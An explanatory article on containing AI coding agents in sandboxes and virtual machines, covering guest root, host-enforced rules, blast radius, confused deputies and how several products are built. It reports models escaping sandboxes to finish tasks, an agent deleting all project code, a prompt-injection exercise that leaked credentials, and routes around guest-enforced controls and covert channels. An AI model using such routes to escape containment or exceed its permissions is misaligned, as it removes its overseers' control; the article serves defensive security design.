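# Sandboxing AI agents in virtual machines: administrator rights, shared resources and containment

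## What is an agent sandbox, and why put one in a virtual machine?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs commands, edits files or operates a browser in a loop until it completes a task. An agent sandbox is an environment that limits what the agent, and any program it starts, can read, change and contact. Sandboxes range from a few rules in the operating system to a virtual machine, which is a complete computer that exists only as software running on a real one. People often give an agent full control of its virtual machine, reasoning that they can delete the machine and start a fresh one whatever the agent does there.

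Analysts of malicious software were running their samples in disposable machines before AI agents existed, and *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (Cardoso, 2026) starts from that practice. An agent that runs programs poses the same problem, except that the suspect code comes from a model, a user or a software package that the agent picked because it looked right.

### What a coding agent needs to do

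Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the project's files and finds that the project depends on a dozen libraries. It installs them with a package manager, a program that downloads and sets up published code. Then it runs the tests, reads the error message, edits a source file and runs the tests again, perhaps many times.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent works. A program called the harness passes the developer's request to the model, then carries out each action the model writes and returns the result to it. Some of the harness's tools do one narrow thing, such as reading a file. The shell tool runs any command, and agents rely on it heavily because no fixed set of tools covers everything programming requires.

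Nearly every step of the task needs wide permissions. Package managers write to directories outside the project, and installing or building a library can run code that its publisher supplied. The tests run code that the model may have written a minute earlier. *Sandlock*, a 2026 paper on confining agents' commands, lists shell commands, downloaded scripts, build steps and third-party plugins among the code that agents routinely execute without a human reading it. By default, all of it runs with the developer's own permissions, as NVIDIA's security testers point out in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. A process that can edit the project can therefore also open the developer's private keys and family photographs.

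Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. In 207 of them, someone had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack, and 42% of those involved system files, personal files or secrets outside the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. People chose to post these reports, so they don't measure the rate of accidents per user.

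### Processes, kernels and machines

A running program is called a process. It can do calculations on its own, but to open a file, make a network connection or start another program, it must send the kernel a request, known as a system call. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control of the hardware. It checks whether each request is allowed, based largely on the account the process runs under. Processes run by the administrator account, called root on Linux, pass almost all of these checks.

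A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. The kernel gives these processes their own file tree, process list and network connections, so the container looks much like a separate computer from the inside.

A virtual machine runs its own operating system on virtual processors, memory and disks provided by software called a hypervisor. The real machine is the host and the virtual machine is the guest. Guest root means full administrator rights inside the virtual machine only. Many agent sandboxes use a microVM, a virtual machine with few virtual devices, which starts fast and gives attackers less to target. To let an agent work on existing files, developers usually add a mount, which is a directory from one machine that appears inside another, either read-only or writable.

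### Which kernel enforces the boundary

Three kinds of boundary are common in agent sandboxes, and they differ most in which kernel handles the agent's system calls.

| Boundary | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | What keeps the agent from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on a process | The host's | Rules in the host kernel on which files and network destinations the process may use |
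| Container | The host's | Separate views of files, processes and network, plus filters on system calls, all in the host kernel |
| Virtual machine | The guest's | The hypervisor and the processor's support for virtualization |

Process rules and containers both confine the agent using the same kernel that runs the host. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on server clusters, concludes that a single vulnerability in that kernel is enough for code to escape from a container. Filters help by limiting which system calls a process may make, but the permitted calls still run in the host kernel with full privileges. Cardoso notes that the default filter in Docker, the most familiar container software, permits hundreds of them. Cardoso's examples of relevant kernel bugs include Dirty Pipe, a 2022 flaw that let a process overwrite data it had permission only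 to read.

In a virtual machine, the same kind of bug would give the agent control of the guest's kernel. To reach the host, the agent would need another flaw, in the hypervisor or a virtual device. The host kernel still does work for the guest, but it receives a narrower set of requests than the hundreds of system calls an ordinary program can make.

All three are hard to rank on a single scale. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, a paper on a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs but declines to say the same of Seatbelt, Apple's system of kernel-enforced rules on a process, because the answer depends on which attacks are considered. Cardoso points out that the user of a virtual machine relies on different code, a guest kernel and a hypervisor, which can also have bugs. Some designs fall in between, such as gVisor, which handles most system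 calls in an ordinary program before they reach the host kernel.

*Sandlock* criticizes both containers and microVMs because they need prepared disk images and take time to start. The delay is noticeable when an agent runs many short commands, but NVIDIA's testers suggest it is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. Starting a new machine for every command would waste time, while using one machine for an afternoon's work adds little delay.

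A virtual machine also lets the agent work with fewer restrictions, which probably matters to many developers as much as the separate kernel. Tight rules on a process tend to interfere with the agent's work. Among the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 41 concerned sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work, and some of these blocked test suites and project builds outright. The harness may then offer to run the failed command again without the sandbox, and after enough such offers people switch the sandbox off. An agent with a whole machine to itself can install system software or rewrite configuration files without needing an exception, so people have much less reason to open the boundary.

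### Boundary, policy and lifecycle

A separate kernel is only one part of a sandbox. Cardoso describes a sandbox as three choices that people tend to confuse: the boundary, the policy and the lifecycle.

The boundary is the line the agent should be unable to cross, such as the edge of a container or virtual machine. The policy sets what may cross it anyway. It covers the directories the agent can read or write, the credentials it can use, and the network destinations the sandbox may contact (the egress allowlist). The sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argued in October 2025 that an agent with open network access could send out any private key it can read, and that an agent with unrestricted file access could tamper with the sandbox to regain network access.

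A sandbox's lifecycle covers what survives after a run. In the microVM sandboxes that Docker's *Isolation layers* describes, software that the agent installs persists when the machine restarts and disappears when the user deletes the sandbox. Edits to a writable mount remain even after deletion, because those files are stored on the host. NVIDIA's testers warn that a long-lived sandbox accumulates credentials and source code from earlier projects, so anyone who gains control of the agent can take more. They suggest destroying the environment after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly.

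Cardoso's sketch of a coding service for many customers shows how these choices work together. The boundary is a microVM. The policy lets the agent use its workspace and connect to an allowlist of network destinations, but forbids mounts from the host. The lifecycle is one session: the service copies a prepared machine at the start and destroys the copy at the end. If only the policy changed, for example to mount a developer's home directory as writable, the hypervisor would work as before but protect much less.

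### From approval prompts to sandboxes

At first, coding agents relied on human approval for safety. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw what it calls approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request the more requests they see. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) cites usage data showing that users approved roughly 93% of requests.

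Most of what an agent proposes is harmless and should be approved, so that number alone does not prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

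The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that would replace most prompts. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to either of these. By then the approval rate in ordinary use had reached 97%, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so people evidently do read when the question is worth reading.

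The same habit appears outside Anthropic's data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secrets, without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

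Reading prompts more carefully would solve only part of this, because a prompt shows the text of a command but little of what the command will do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent asks to build a project that depends on a malicious library. The build command looks innocuous, so even a careful developer would approve it, but the library's own build script then reads a private key and alters the developer's settings.

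A sandbox can reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. Anthropic added one to Claude Code that uses operating-system rules to limit what commands can do. They can change files in the working directory and contact approved servers, and they run without a prompt within those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut the number of prompts by 84%, though that figure doesn't directly measure how many accidents were avoided. The argument for safety is that the limits apply even when nobody is paying attention, and that people are more likely to read prompts when they see few of them.

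Many developers run coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in one, even though the group was technical and included many security workers. The automated check that Anthropic made the default for most individual and team users in August 2026 blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment. Human testers blocked far fewer, but the check still missed about one in nine, and Anthropic describes it as a layer to use inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* explains that the harness guides what an agent tries, while the infrastructure controls what it can do. It adds that the infrastructure's policy can itself be wrong.

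### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineers group the risks by source. One source is the user, who may be malicious or may tell the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. Another is the model, which may take a harmful action nobody requested. Some of these actions are mistakes. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent told to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. Other harmful actions happen because the model is capable, and Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. It expects more capable models to make fewer crude errors but find more workarounds that nobody thought to block.

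The remaining source is an outside attacker, who can attack the software around the agent in conventional ways or use prompt injection. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a project file, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

It is not obvious which of these matters most. NVIDIA's testers regard prompt injection as the primary threat, yet Zhong and colleagues traced only 21 of their 290 reports to it. The model was a cause of some kind in 168 reports, including those 21. Some of that gap must come from what people notice. Users post about an erased folder the same day, whereas the silent theft of a password tends to become public only when a security researcher demonstrates it.

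A single incident can also involve several sources of risk. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, during an internal exercise, tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher never touched the machine, the employee was doing a colleague a favor, and the model was following its user's instructions. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, or blocking the transfer, would have prevented the leak regardless of who was at fault. The main attraction of a sandbox is that it limits the blast radius (everything the agent could damage, change or disclose in the worst case), whatever the cause.

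A sealed machine would contain an agent best, but hardly anyone could use one. The developer wants the repaired files back, the package manager has to download libraries, and the model usually runs on a company's servers. Each of these requires a way through the boundary. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that an agent in any sandbox with network access can still leak data it can read, and that an agent with a writable mount of the project can still alter its code. So even if the virtual machine is strong enough to let the agent do anything inside, its users still need to know what the agent can affect outside.

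## What does administrator access inside a virtual machine allow?

An agent with guest root can do almost anything inside its virtual machine. It can overwrite any file on the guest's disk, stop any process, add or delete user accounts, rewrite the firewall, switch off logging and load new code into the guest's kernel. Developers mostly grant these rights for routine tasks, such as installing a system library or starting a database. In Docker's sandboxes the agent runs under an ordinary account but can use sudo, a command that runs other commands as root, so in practice it always has guest root.

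Administrator access inside the virtual machine gives the agent no direct rights over the host. The guest kernel records that the agent has root access, but the host kernel keeps its own records and never uses the guest's. The host treats the whole virtual machine as an ordinary program, with the permissions of the host account that started it.

The same separation also limits monitoring from the host. Security teams at companies that tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, asked why the monitoring software on employees' computers couldn't track what the agent was doing. Anthropic explained that this software runs on the host, where the virtual machine appears only as an opaque hypervisor process.

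Privilege is what a kernel lets a process do on the machine that the kernel runs, while reach is how far the effects of an action can spread beyond that machine. Docker's handling of containers shows the difference. Agents often need to build and run containers, so each Docker sandbox has its own copy of the Docker Engine, the background program that creates them. The agent can wreck everything that engine manages without affecting the developer's own containers, which belong to a different engine on the host. Docker warns that connecting a sandbox to the host's engine instead would give the agent full access to the developer's environment. The agent could have that access even without being root in the guest.

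### Who enforces the rule?

Whether an agent with guest root can disable a safeguard depends on what enforces it. The agent can stop, replace or reconfigure any program that runs inside the guest, but guest root gives it no control over rules enforced by the hypervisor, a program on the host or a network device outside.

A firewall inside the guest can enforce a rule that an agent may contact only two websites. The *Egress control* manual page for ccvm, a tool that runs Claude in a virtual machine, describes such a firewall, which a service running as root installs without the agent's involvement. As long as the agent has an ordinary account, the guest's kernel rejects its attempts to change the firewall, but an agent that became guest root could delete the rules.

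Docker enforces the same kind of rule through a proxy on the host, a program that receives each outgoing connection and decides whether to pass it on. The agent can freely change the guest's network settings, but its connections still have to go through the proxy. In Cowork's cloud sessions, all traffic leaving the sandbox also passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.

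Whether guest root can override a setting depends on what enforces it, which the settings file may not show. If a directory is mounted as read-only, guest root can change that setting when only the guest's kernel applies it, but can't write to the directory when the host's file-sharing software refuses the writes. Docker offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of a project and sees the original through a read-only mount. Docker says the agent can't alter the original even with full root in the guest, which can be true only if something outside the guest refuses the writes.

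AWS built Firecracker, its microVM software, on this assumption. AWS treats the programs that customers run in a guest as malicious, and it wants barriers that customers can't disable by mistake. The test also works for sandboxes without a hypervisor. In *Inside Claude Managed Agents*, Pluto Security studied the agents that Anthropic hosts in its own cloud and found the agent running as root with one of the usual system call filters turned off. Pluto concluded that this was deliberate, because the boundary in that product is gVisor, which runs outside the agent's control.

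A rule that passes the test will survive, but it may still be a poor rule. Docker's default list of permitted destinations includes a wildcard for Google's APIs, which Docker notes covers many services beyond AI. The host's proxy will enforce the list as written, so it will also allow connections to services that nobody needs.

### Claude Cowork's six mechanisms

Anthropic applied much the same test in describing the virtual machine that Cowork uses on a customer's computer. It lists six main isolation mechanisms, two of which are enforced outside the guest's kernel and would still work if the agent gained root access in the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal because it relies on the outer layers for the rest.

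For *Inside Claude Cowork*, Pluto Security's analysts took apart the Mac version of Claude Cowork, reading its logs and program code and opening the guest's disk image. The guest's main background service, coworkd, ran as root with several standard protections switched off, and the guest's firewall contained no rules. The analysts concluded that the virtual machine itself was the security boundary.

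The design does not rely on the guest for containment, so the guest's empty firewall and unprotected root service are consistent with it, though they would be alarming on an ordinary server. However, the rules enforced outside the guest have to be complete, because little inside it would compensate for a gap.

The table below uses the test to sort safeguards that Anthropic and Pluto Security describe for Cowork sessions on a customer's computer. It does not reproduce Anthropic's list of six.

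| Safeguard | Who enforces it | If the agent becomes guest root |
|---|---|---|
| The guest has its own memory and processes | The hypervisor | It still holds |
| The user's stored credentials stay in the host's keychain | The host | It still holds |
| Commands may contact only approved destinations | A proxy on the host, by Pluto Security's account | It still holds |
| Each session has its own user account | The guest's kernel | The agent can act as any user |
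| Commands may make only certain system calls | The guest | The agent can probably get around it |
| Requests to Anthropic's servers must carry this machine's own token | A proxy in the guest, by Anthropic's account | The agent can tamper with the proxy |

The last row shows why some rules are enforced inside the guest anyway. Anthropic wanted Cowork to reach its servers only as the user's own session, never with a key supplied by an attacker. Its servers couldn't apply that rule because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. Software inside the virtual machine can identify where a request came from, so Anthropic put the check there.

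Pluto Security says the same proxy runs on the host, but Anthropic, which built it, places it in the guest and is more likely to be right. The certificates that Pluto Security recovered also support Anthropic's account, since they list coworkd, a service in the guest, as their issuer. The location matters because a proxy in the guest fails the test that one on the host would pass. Anthropic explains why it chose the guest over its own servers but doesn't discuss the host, which could presumably also identify the virtual machine that had sent a request.

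Some of Cowork's actions take place outside the guest. In the original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user. If the machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop onto the host and left only the execution of commands in the guest. Anthropic says the move had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. But it notes that in these local sessions the desktop application reads and writes files in the user's chosen folders and fetches web pages. The application's permission system limits those actions, and rules about root access in the guest do not affect them.

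By October 2026, Cowork ran in Anthropic's cloud by default, and only existing desktop installations could still run it locally.

### What the agent can reach

A diagram can show an agent's reach as arrows between agents, people, programs or whole machines. An arrow goes from A to B if A can write something that B reads or runs, or if A can ask B to do something using rights that A lacks.

The blast radius consists of the agent and everything that can be reached from it by following arrows, either directly or through other places. Mathematically, it is the smallest set that contains the agent and has no arrows leading out of it.

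The map shows the worst case. An arrow from A to B means that A could influence B, although B may well notice and refuse. An arrow is much less dangerous when a developer reads every change before running it, but it still belongs on the map because a developer in a hurry might skip that review.

An agent can leak a secret only if it can read the secret and has a way to pass it to someone who shouldn't have it. In Docker's private-copy mode, the agent can't change the developer's original files, but it can read the whole project directory, including password files that the developer deliberately kept out of version control. Whether the agent can pass those passwords on depends on its other connections.

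Some paths out of a sandbox are easy to overlook. Docker warns that a program in one of its local sandboxes can place text on the host's clipboard, so a user who has run untrusted code should check the clipboard before pasting. Docker also lets several sandboxes share a store of skills on the host, which are instructions and scripts that agents load for particular tasks. Each sandbox has its own kernel, and none can contact another over the network. But an agent that can write to the store can change the instructions that an agent in another sandbox follows later, even if the second agent has read-only access. Docker therefore treats all sandboxes that share a store as part of the same trust boundary. Taking guest root away from the agents would not prevent this, because writing to the store doesn't require it.

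### Two agents compared

Two hypothetical agents run in separate virtual machines. The sealed agent has root access in its guest, but its machine has no mounts and no network connection. The connected agent is an ordinary user in its guest, but it can write to the developer's home directory through a mount and to a package cache, a server that fetches software packages from the internet and keeps copies for many machines.

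| | Sealed agent | Connected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rights inside its own guest | Root | Ordinary user |
| Can it replace the guest's kernel? | Yes | No |
| Can it read private keys in the developer's home directory? | No | Yes |
| Can it change how the developer's programs behave? | No | Yes, through their settings files |
| Can it affect other machines? | No | Yes, through packages they install |
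| What does deleting the virtual machine undo? | Everything the agent did | Only the changes inside the guest |

The connected agent has less privilege but can do far more harm. A home directory contains files that the developer's programs read when they start, including scripts that run whenever a terminal opens. By changing these files, the agent can gain access to the developer's account and everything the account can use, such as company source code or cloud services. It can also use the cache to affect every machine that installs packages from it, and whatever those machines can change. The agent can do all this without breaking any rule in its guest.

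An agent sealed inside a virtual machine can reach almost nothing outside it. It could still attack a flaw in the hypervisor, and such flaws exist. Anyone who copies its code out of the machine and runs it also gives it a way to affect other systems. In practice, such an agent would have one limited connection to the outside, which is at least easier to monitor than a shared home directory.

Giving the connected agent guest root as well might not expand what it can reach outside the virtual machine. It would matter if a rule inside the guest had been limiting that access. Suppose the host shares a whole disk with the guest, and the guest's permissions hide all but one folder from the agent's account. Once the agent becomes guest root, it can reach the rest of the disk too. The safest way to map the agent's reach is to assume that it already has guest root and disregard every rule that the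 guest enforces.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Researchers have been concerned for more than fifty years about where information can go, as well as what a program is allowed to open. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program written by someone else. The operating system stops the program from opening the customer's other files, but the program must read the data it was given and could pass that data to whoever owns the program. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem, and observed that the customer usually sees no sign of a leak.

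Lampson listed ways the service could leak data. It could remember the data until its owner next called it, save it in a file the owner can read, or send it to the owner in a message. It could also hide information in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy.

The list also includes a leak through files that the service can only read. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open. The service can signal a one by opening a file or a zero by leaving it closed, and the owner reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. With two more files to mark when each bit has been sent and received, the service can transmit any data without writing to a file. It could also leak data by varying its load on the computer while an outside program measures how much the system slows down.

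Lampson's first rule for preventing leaks was total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. The rule would work, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because it would also have to forbid ordinary requests to the operating system, which can leak information. Lampson replaced it with a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it not to pass anything on.

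Checking what the agent touches directly isn't enough, because a program that the agent can influence may have connections of its own. The search has to follow those connections too, and it can stop only at a component that can be trusted not to carry the effect further. A shared cache that passes on whatever it receives doesn't qualify, even if it runs on a trusted server.

Lampson sorted the leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places the service can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry some information but can carry more than intended. Covert channels, such as the load on the system, were never meant to carry information. To block the last two, Lampson proposed that the customer decide what goes into them and the operating system enforce the decision, perhaps by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. Because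 this could be inefficient, a customer might prefer to limit how fast data could leak.

The sealed agent shares a processor with other programs, so a covert channel may exist, but a slow and noisy signal is useful only if someone outside is listening for it. Most working agents have a writable folder or an approved internet connection, which can carry far more information with far less effort. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, which is a good reason to start with few connections.

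Lampson's paper is about leaks and largely sets aside the possibility that the service returns bad results. Lampson saw no general technical solution to that problem short of certifying the program, but noted that the customer would at least have the incorrect output as evidence. This is less reassuring for a coding agent, because its output is often a program and people may discover that it is wrong only after someone has run it. An assessment of what an agent can affect therefore has to include the things that other people run as well as the secrets they might receive.

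### Hardy's confused deputy

The other kind of arrow, in which A asks B to use B's greater rights, comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with some inessential details changed. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the company had given it permission to write in its own system directory to save them.

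Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place to write debugging information. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records. Tymshare lost its billing information even though the operating system had applied its access rules exactly as written.

The obvious repairs don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write into the system directory, but some users might have good reason to save files there. It could reject the billing file's name as an output destination, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Hardy pointed out that the code for saving debugging information was correct when it was written. It became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

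Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having some authority from the user and some from the company, with no way to tell the operating system which to apply. Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a particular file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to write there, because they would have no capability for that file to give it.

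Rajani, Garg and Rezk later analysed the problem formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and they related confused deputies to the older computer security question of whether untrusted information can influence things that should be protected from it.

Agent sandboxes contain many potential deputies. Developers often store their private keys in an SSH agent, a program (unrelated to AI agents) that signs things or logs in to servers on request without revealing the keys. Docker's sandboxes connect to the developer's SSH agent by default if one is available. The keys stay on the host, but, as Docker explains, any process in the sandbox can request a signature. While the sandbox is running, the AI agent can therefore do much of what it could do with the key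 itself. A stolen key would still be worse, because a thief could keep using it after the developer deleted the sandbox.

Anthropic chose the opposite default for coding sessions in its desktop application on Macs and Linux. Its guide for government customers, *Security and data handling*, explains that sandboxed commands cannot reach a signing program of this kind. On a Mac the user can make an exception, but this lets every sandboxed command in that user's coding sessions request signatures, not just the command that needed it. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because it could use a permission granted for one purpose for other purposes too.

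Another example is local tool servers, which are programs on the user's computer that let an agent work with databases or other applications. In both Docker's and Anthropic's designs, they run outside the virtual machine with the user's rights. If a tool server deletes databases on request, an agent with access to that server can delete them from inside an otherwise well-sealed virtual machine.

The program that decides when to apply a sandbox may itself be led to misuse its authority. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox makes this decision for each command, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get it to run a command unsandboxed. Cowork's original design had no such process, so nothing in it had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic cites this as an advantage of that design, along with the hypervisor.

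An agent can also be the confused deputy. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not distinguish instructions from data. Hardy's compiler could at least identify which file name came from the user, but a model processes its user's request and an attacker's hidden instructions as one stream of text and may use the user's authority to carry out either. Anyone who can write something the agent reads may therefore be able to reach everything the agent can.

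### Is it still worth limiting the agent inside the guest?

Docker gives the agent sudo and states that the hypervisor boundary is its isolation control, "not in-VM privilege separation". This comes close to the view that careful permissions inside the guest are wasted effort if guest root gives no rights over the host.

Withholding root inside the guest still slows an attacker down. A program with an ordinary account usually has to find a flaw in the guest's kernel before it can work directly on the virtual devices that connect the guest to the hypervisor. This takes time, and a failed attempt may crash the guest or leave traces. Withholding root is a weak barrier on its own, since kernels have many flaws and capable agents can look for them, but it has little downside when the agent doesn't need root.

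Permission limits inside the guest also prevent accidents. Much of the harm in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected began with a mistake by the model. An agent that has misunderstood its task isn't trying to get around restrictions, so a "permission denied" error may be enough to stop it from erasing the guest's system files. If the files were erased, the user could replace the virtual machine but would lose any unsaved work in it.

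The strongest reason to deny an agent root is that some guests enforce rules that matter. ccvm's firewall works only while the agent is not root, and so does Cowork's check on requests to Anthropic's servers. Designers may sometimes not realize how much depends on such a rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes how local Cowork sessions shared the Mac's files through a mount that only guest root was supposed to open. In July 2026, researchers reported that a flaw in the guest's kernel had been enough to open it. Until then, the agent's ordinary account had been protecting the host, whose safety should never have depended on it.

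Whether to grant guest root therefore depends on which controls and data are kept inside the guest. Docker's choice is reasonable to the extent that its proxy, file-sharing rules and stored credentials really are on the host. In a sandbox like ccvm's, the same choice would remove the main network restriction. Guest root can also rewrite any log that stays in the guest until someone collects it. If investigators will need the logs after an incident, the sandbox should send them out as the agent works, to a place where the agent can add entries but can't change old ones.

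## How are sandboxes for coding agents built?

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test runs a command that installs a missing library in the project's folder and then runs the tests. The command has to read the project, download the library from a package registry (a public server that distributes libraries), write new files and run code that strangers wrote. Anthropic's claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, as well as Docker Sandboxes, can all run this command. They differ in where it runs, what limits it and where the new files end up.

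### claude.ai: a temporary container on Anthropic's servers

claude.ai is Anthropic's chat service, which can also write and run code. It can't see the developer's disk, so the developer first uploads the relevant files. When Claude writes the install command, the service runs it on Anthropic's servers in a container that exists only for that session.

Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists the main registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust among the approved network destinations. Individual subscribers have network access by default, so Claude can normally install packages from these registries. Enterprise customers have it switched off by default, which limits Claude to the packages Anthropic preinstalled. Claude then runs the tests and edits the source file, and the developer downloads the result. The original project doesn't change until the developer copies the new file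 into it.

This design gives Anthropic a fairly traditional security problem. Since no code runs on a user's machine, Anthropic describes its task as protecting its own servers and keeping customers apart. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace. Uploading a few spreadsheets is easy, but few developers would want to upload a large project every morning and copy each change back by hand.

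### How gVisor and Firecracker work

The containers behind claude.ai use gVisor, which adds a second kernel. In an ordinary container, when the install command opens a file, the host's kernel handles the whole system call. In the design that gVisor (2019) describes, a component called the platform intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry, a kernel that runs as a program on the host.

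The Sentry carries out the call with its own code instead of forwarding it to the host's kernel. It needs some help from the host, but gVisor gives it very few privileges and an isolated view of the host's files. An attacker who took over the Sentry would therefore control a process that the host's kernel still restricts. When the Sentry can't serve a request within those limits, it passes the request to the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more access. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, and each container in it has its own Gofer.

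gVisor is written in Go, a programming language whose built-in checks prevent many of the memory errors that plague kernels. Go often makes it slower, too.

Firecracker, the microVM software from AWS, runs a real Linux kernel inside a virtual machine. When a program in the guest opens a file, the guest's kernel handles the call. To read from the disk or send data over the network, that kernel uses a virtual device, which Firecracker operates from an ordinary process on the host. The processor's virtualization features keep the guest's memory separate.

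A conventional virtual machine divides the work in much the same way, but it usually imitates far more hardware, such as graphics cards and USB controllers, so that it can run almost any operating system. The code for each device runs on the host and handles input from the guest, so a bug in it may let a program in the guest escape to the host. AWS left out most of these devices because programs on a server need little more than a disk and a network connection.

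A program that depends on an unusual Linux feature is more likely to work in Firecracker, because gVisor reimplements Linux and doesn't cover all of it. But gVisor can run without hardware virtualization, which is useful on rented cloud servers. These are often virtual machines already and may not allow other virtual machines to run inside them. *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, a promotional page from gVisor, adds that microVMs start slowly and keep memory they aren't using. The unused memory is the more serious problem for a company that runs thousands of sandboxes at once.

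### Claude Code: limits on each shell command

Claude Code works on the developer's own computer, in the project's existing folder. Its sandbox restricts the shell commands that Claude runs and is off until the developer or an administrator turns it on. Once it is on, Claude Code starts the install command under Seatbelt on a Mac, or on Linux under bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the computer. The restrictions also apply to every process that the command starts, including any installation script that comes with the library.

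By default, the command can write to the working directory and a temporary directory. The library is therefore installed immediately in the real project folder, while writes to the rest of the home directory fail. Anthropic keeps a few files in the working directory read-only, including Claude Code's own settings. A command that could change those settings might give itself more permissions.

The command can reach the network only through a proxy, which runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox and checks the name of each destination. The list of allowed destinations starts empty, so in the standard mode Claude Code asks the developer for approval at the first download from a registry. Most database drivers and some other tools don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved server.

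Some commands, such as Docker's command-line tool, can't work under these limits, which is a problem if the tests need a database in a container. The developer can exempt such commands from the sandbox, and they then run with the developer's full access. Claude can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, unless someone has disabled that option.

The sandbox has other gaps that a developer could easily miss:

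- Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide from them.
- Claude's file-editing tools, local tool servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments) all operate outside the sandbox. If the developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, Claude's own file-reading tool can still open it.
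- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless a setting tells it to stop. It never sandboxes commands that run directly on Windows.

The sandbox probably allows wide read access because programming tools keep their libraries and settings all over the disk, and hiding most of it would break ordinary builds. In return, the developer gets a sandbox that starts quickly and uses the tools already on the computer. It suits someone watching the agent work. For fully unattended runs, Anthropic considers it insufficient on its own and recommends running the entire Claude Code process inside a stronger boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine, with Firecracker as one option.

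### Claude Cowork: from the user's computer to the cloud

Anthropic built Cowork for office workers, who are less likely than developers to understand a shell command. It concluded that the boundary for these users should always be on, because they can't be expected to judge when an exception is safe.

In a local session, the install command runs inside a Linux virtual machine, under the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The virtual machine mounts the folder the user chose, so a library installed in that folder is immediately on the real disk. Anthropic offers read-only mounts, writable mounts and a mode that allows changes but not deletion. In that last mode, an agent can still ruin a document by overwriting it.

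According to Anthropic, the original design made only that folder and Cowork's settings folder visible to the guest. But The Next Web reported a flaw that showed the mount exposed much more of the host on Macs.

Anthropic moved the agent's control loop to the host so that Cowork could keep working when its virtual machine fails. If the machine doesn't start, shell commands report that the workspace is unavailable, but the file and web tools still work, and Claude can help the user find the fault.

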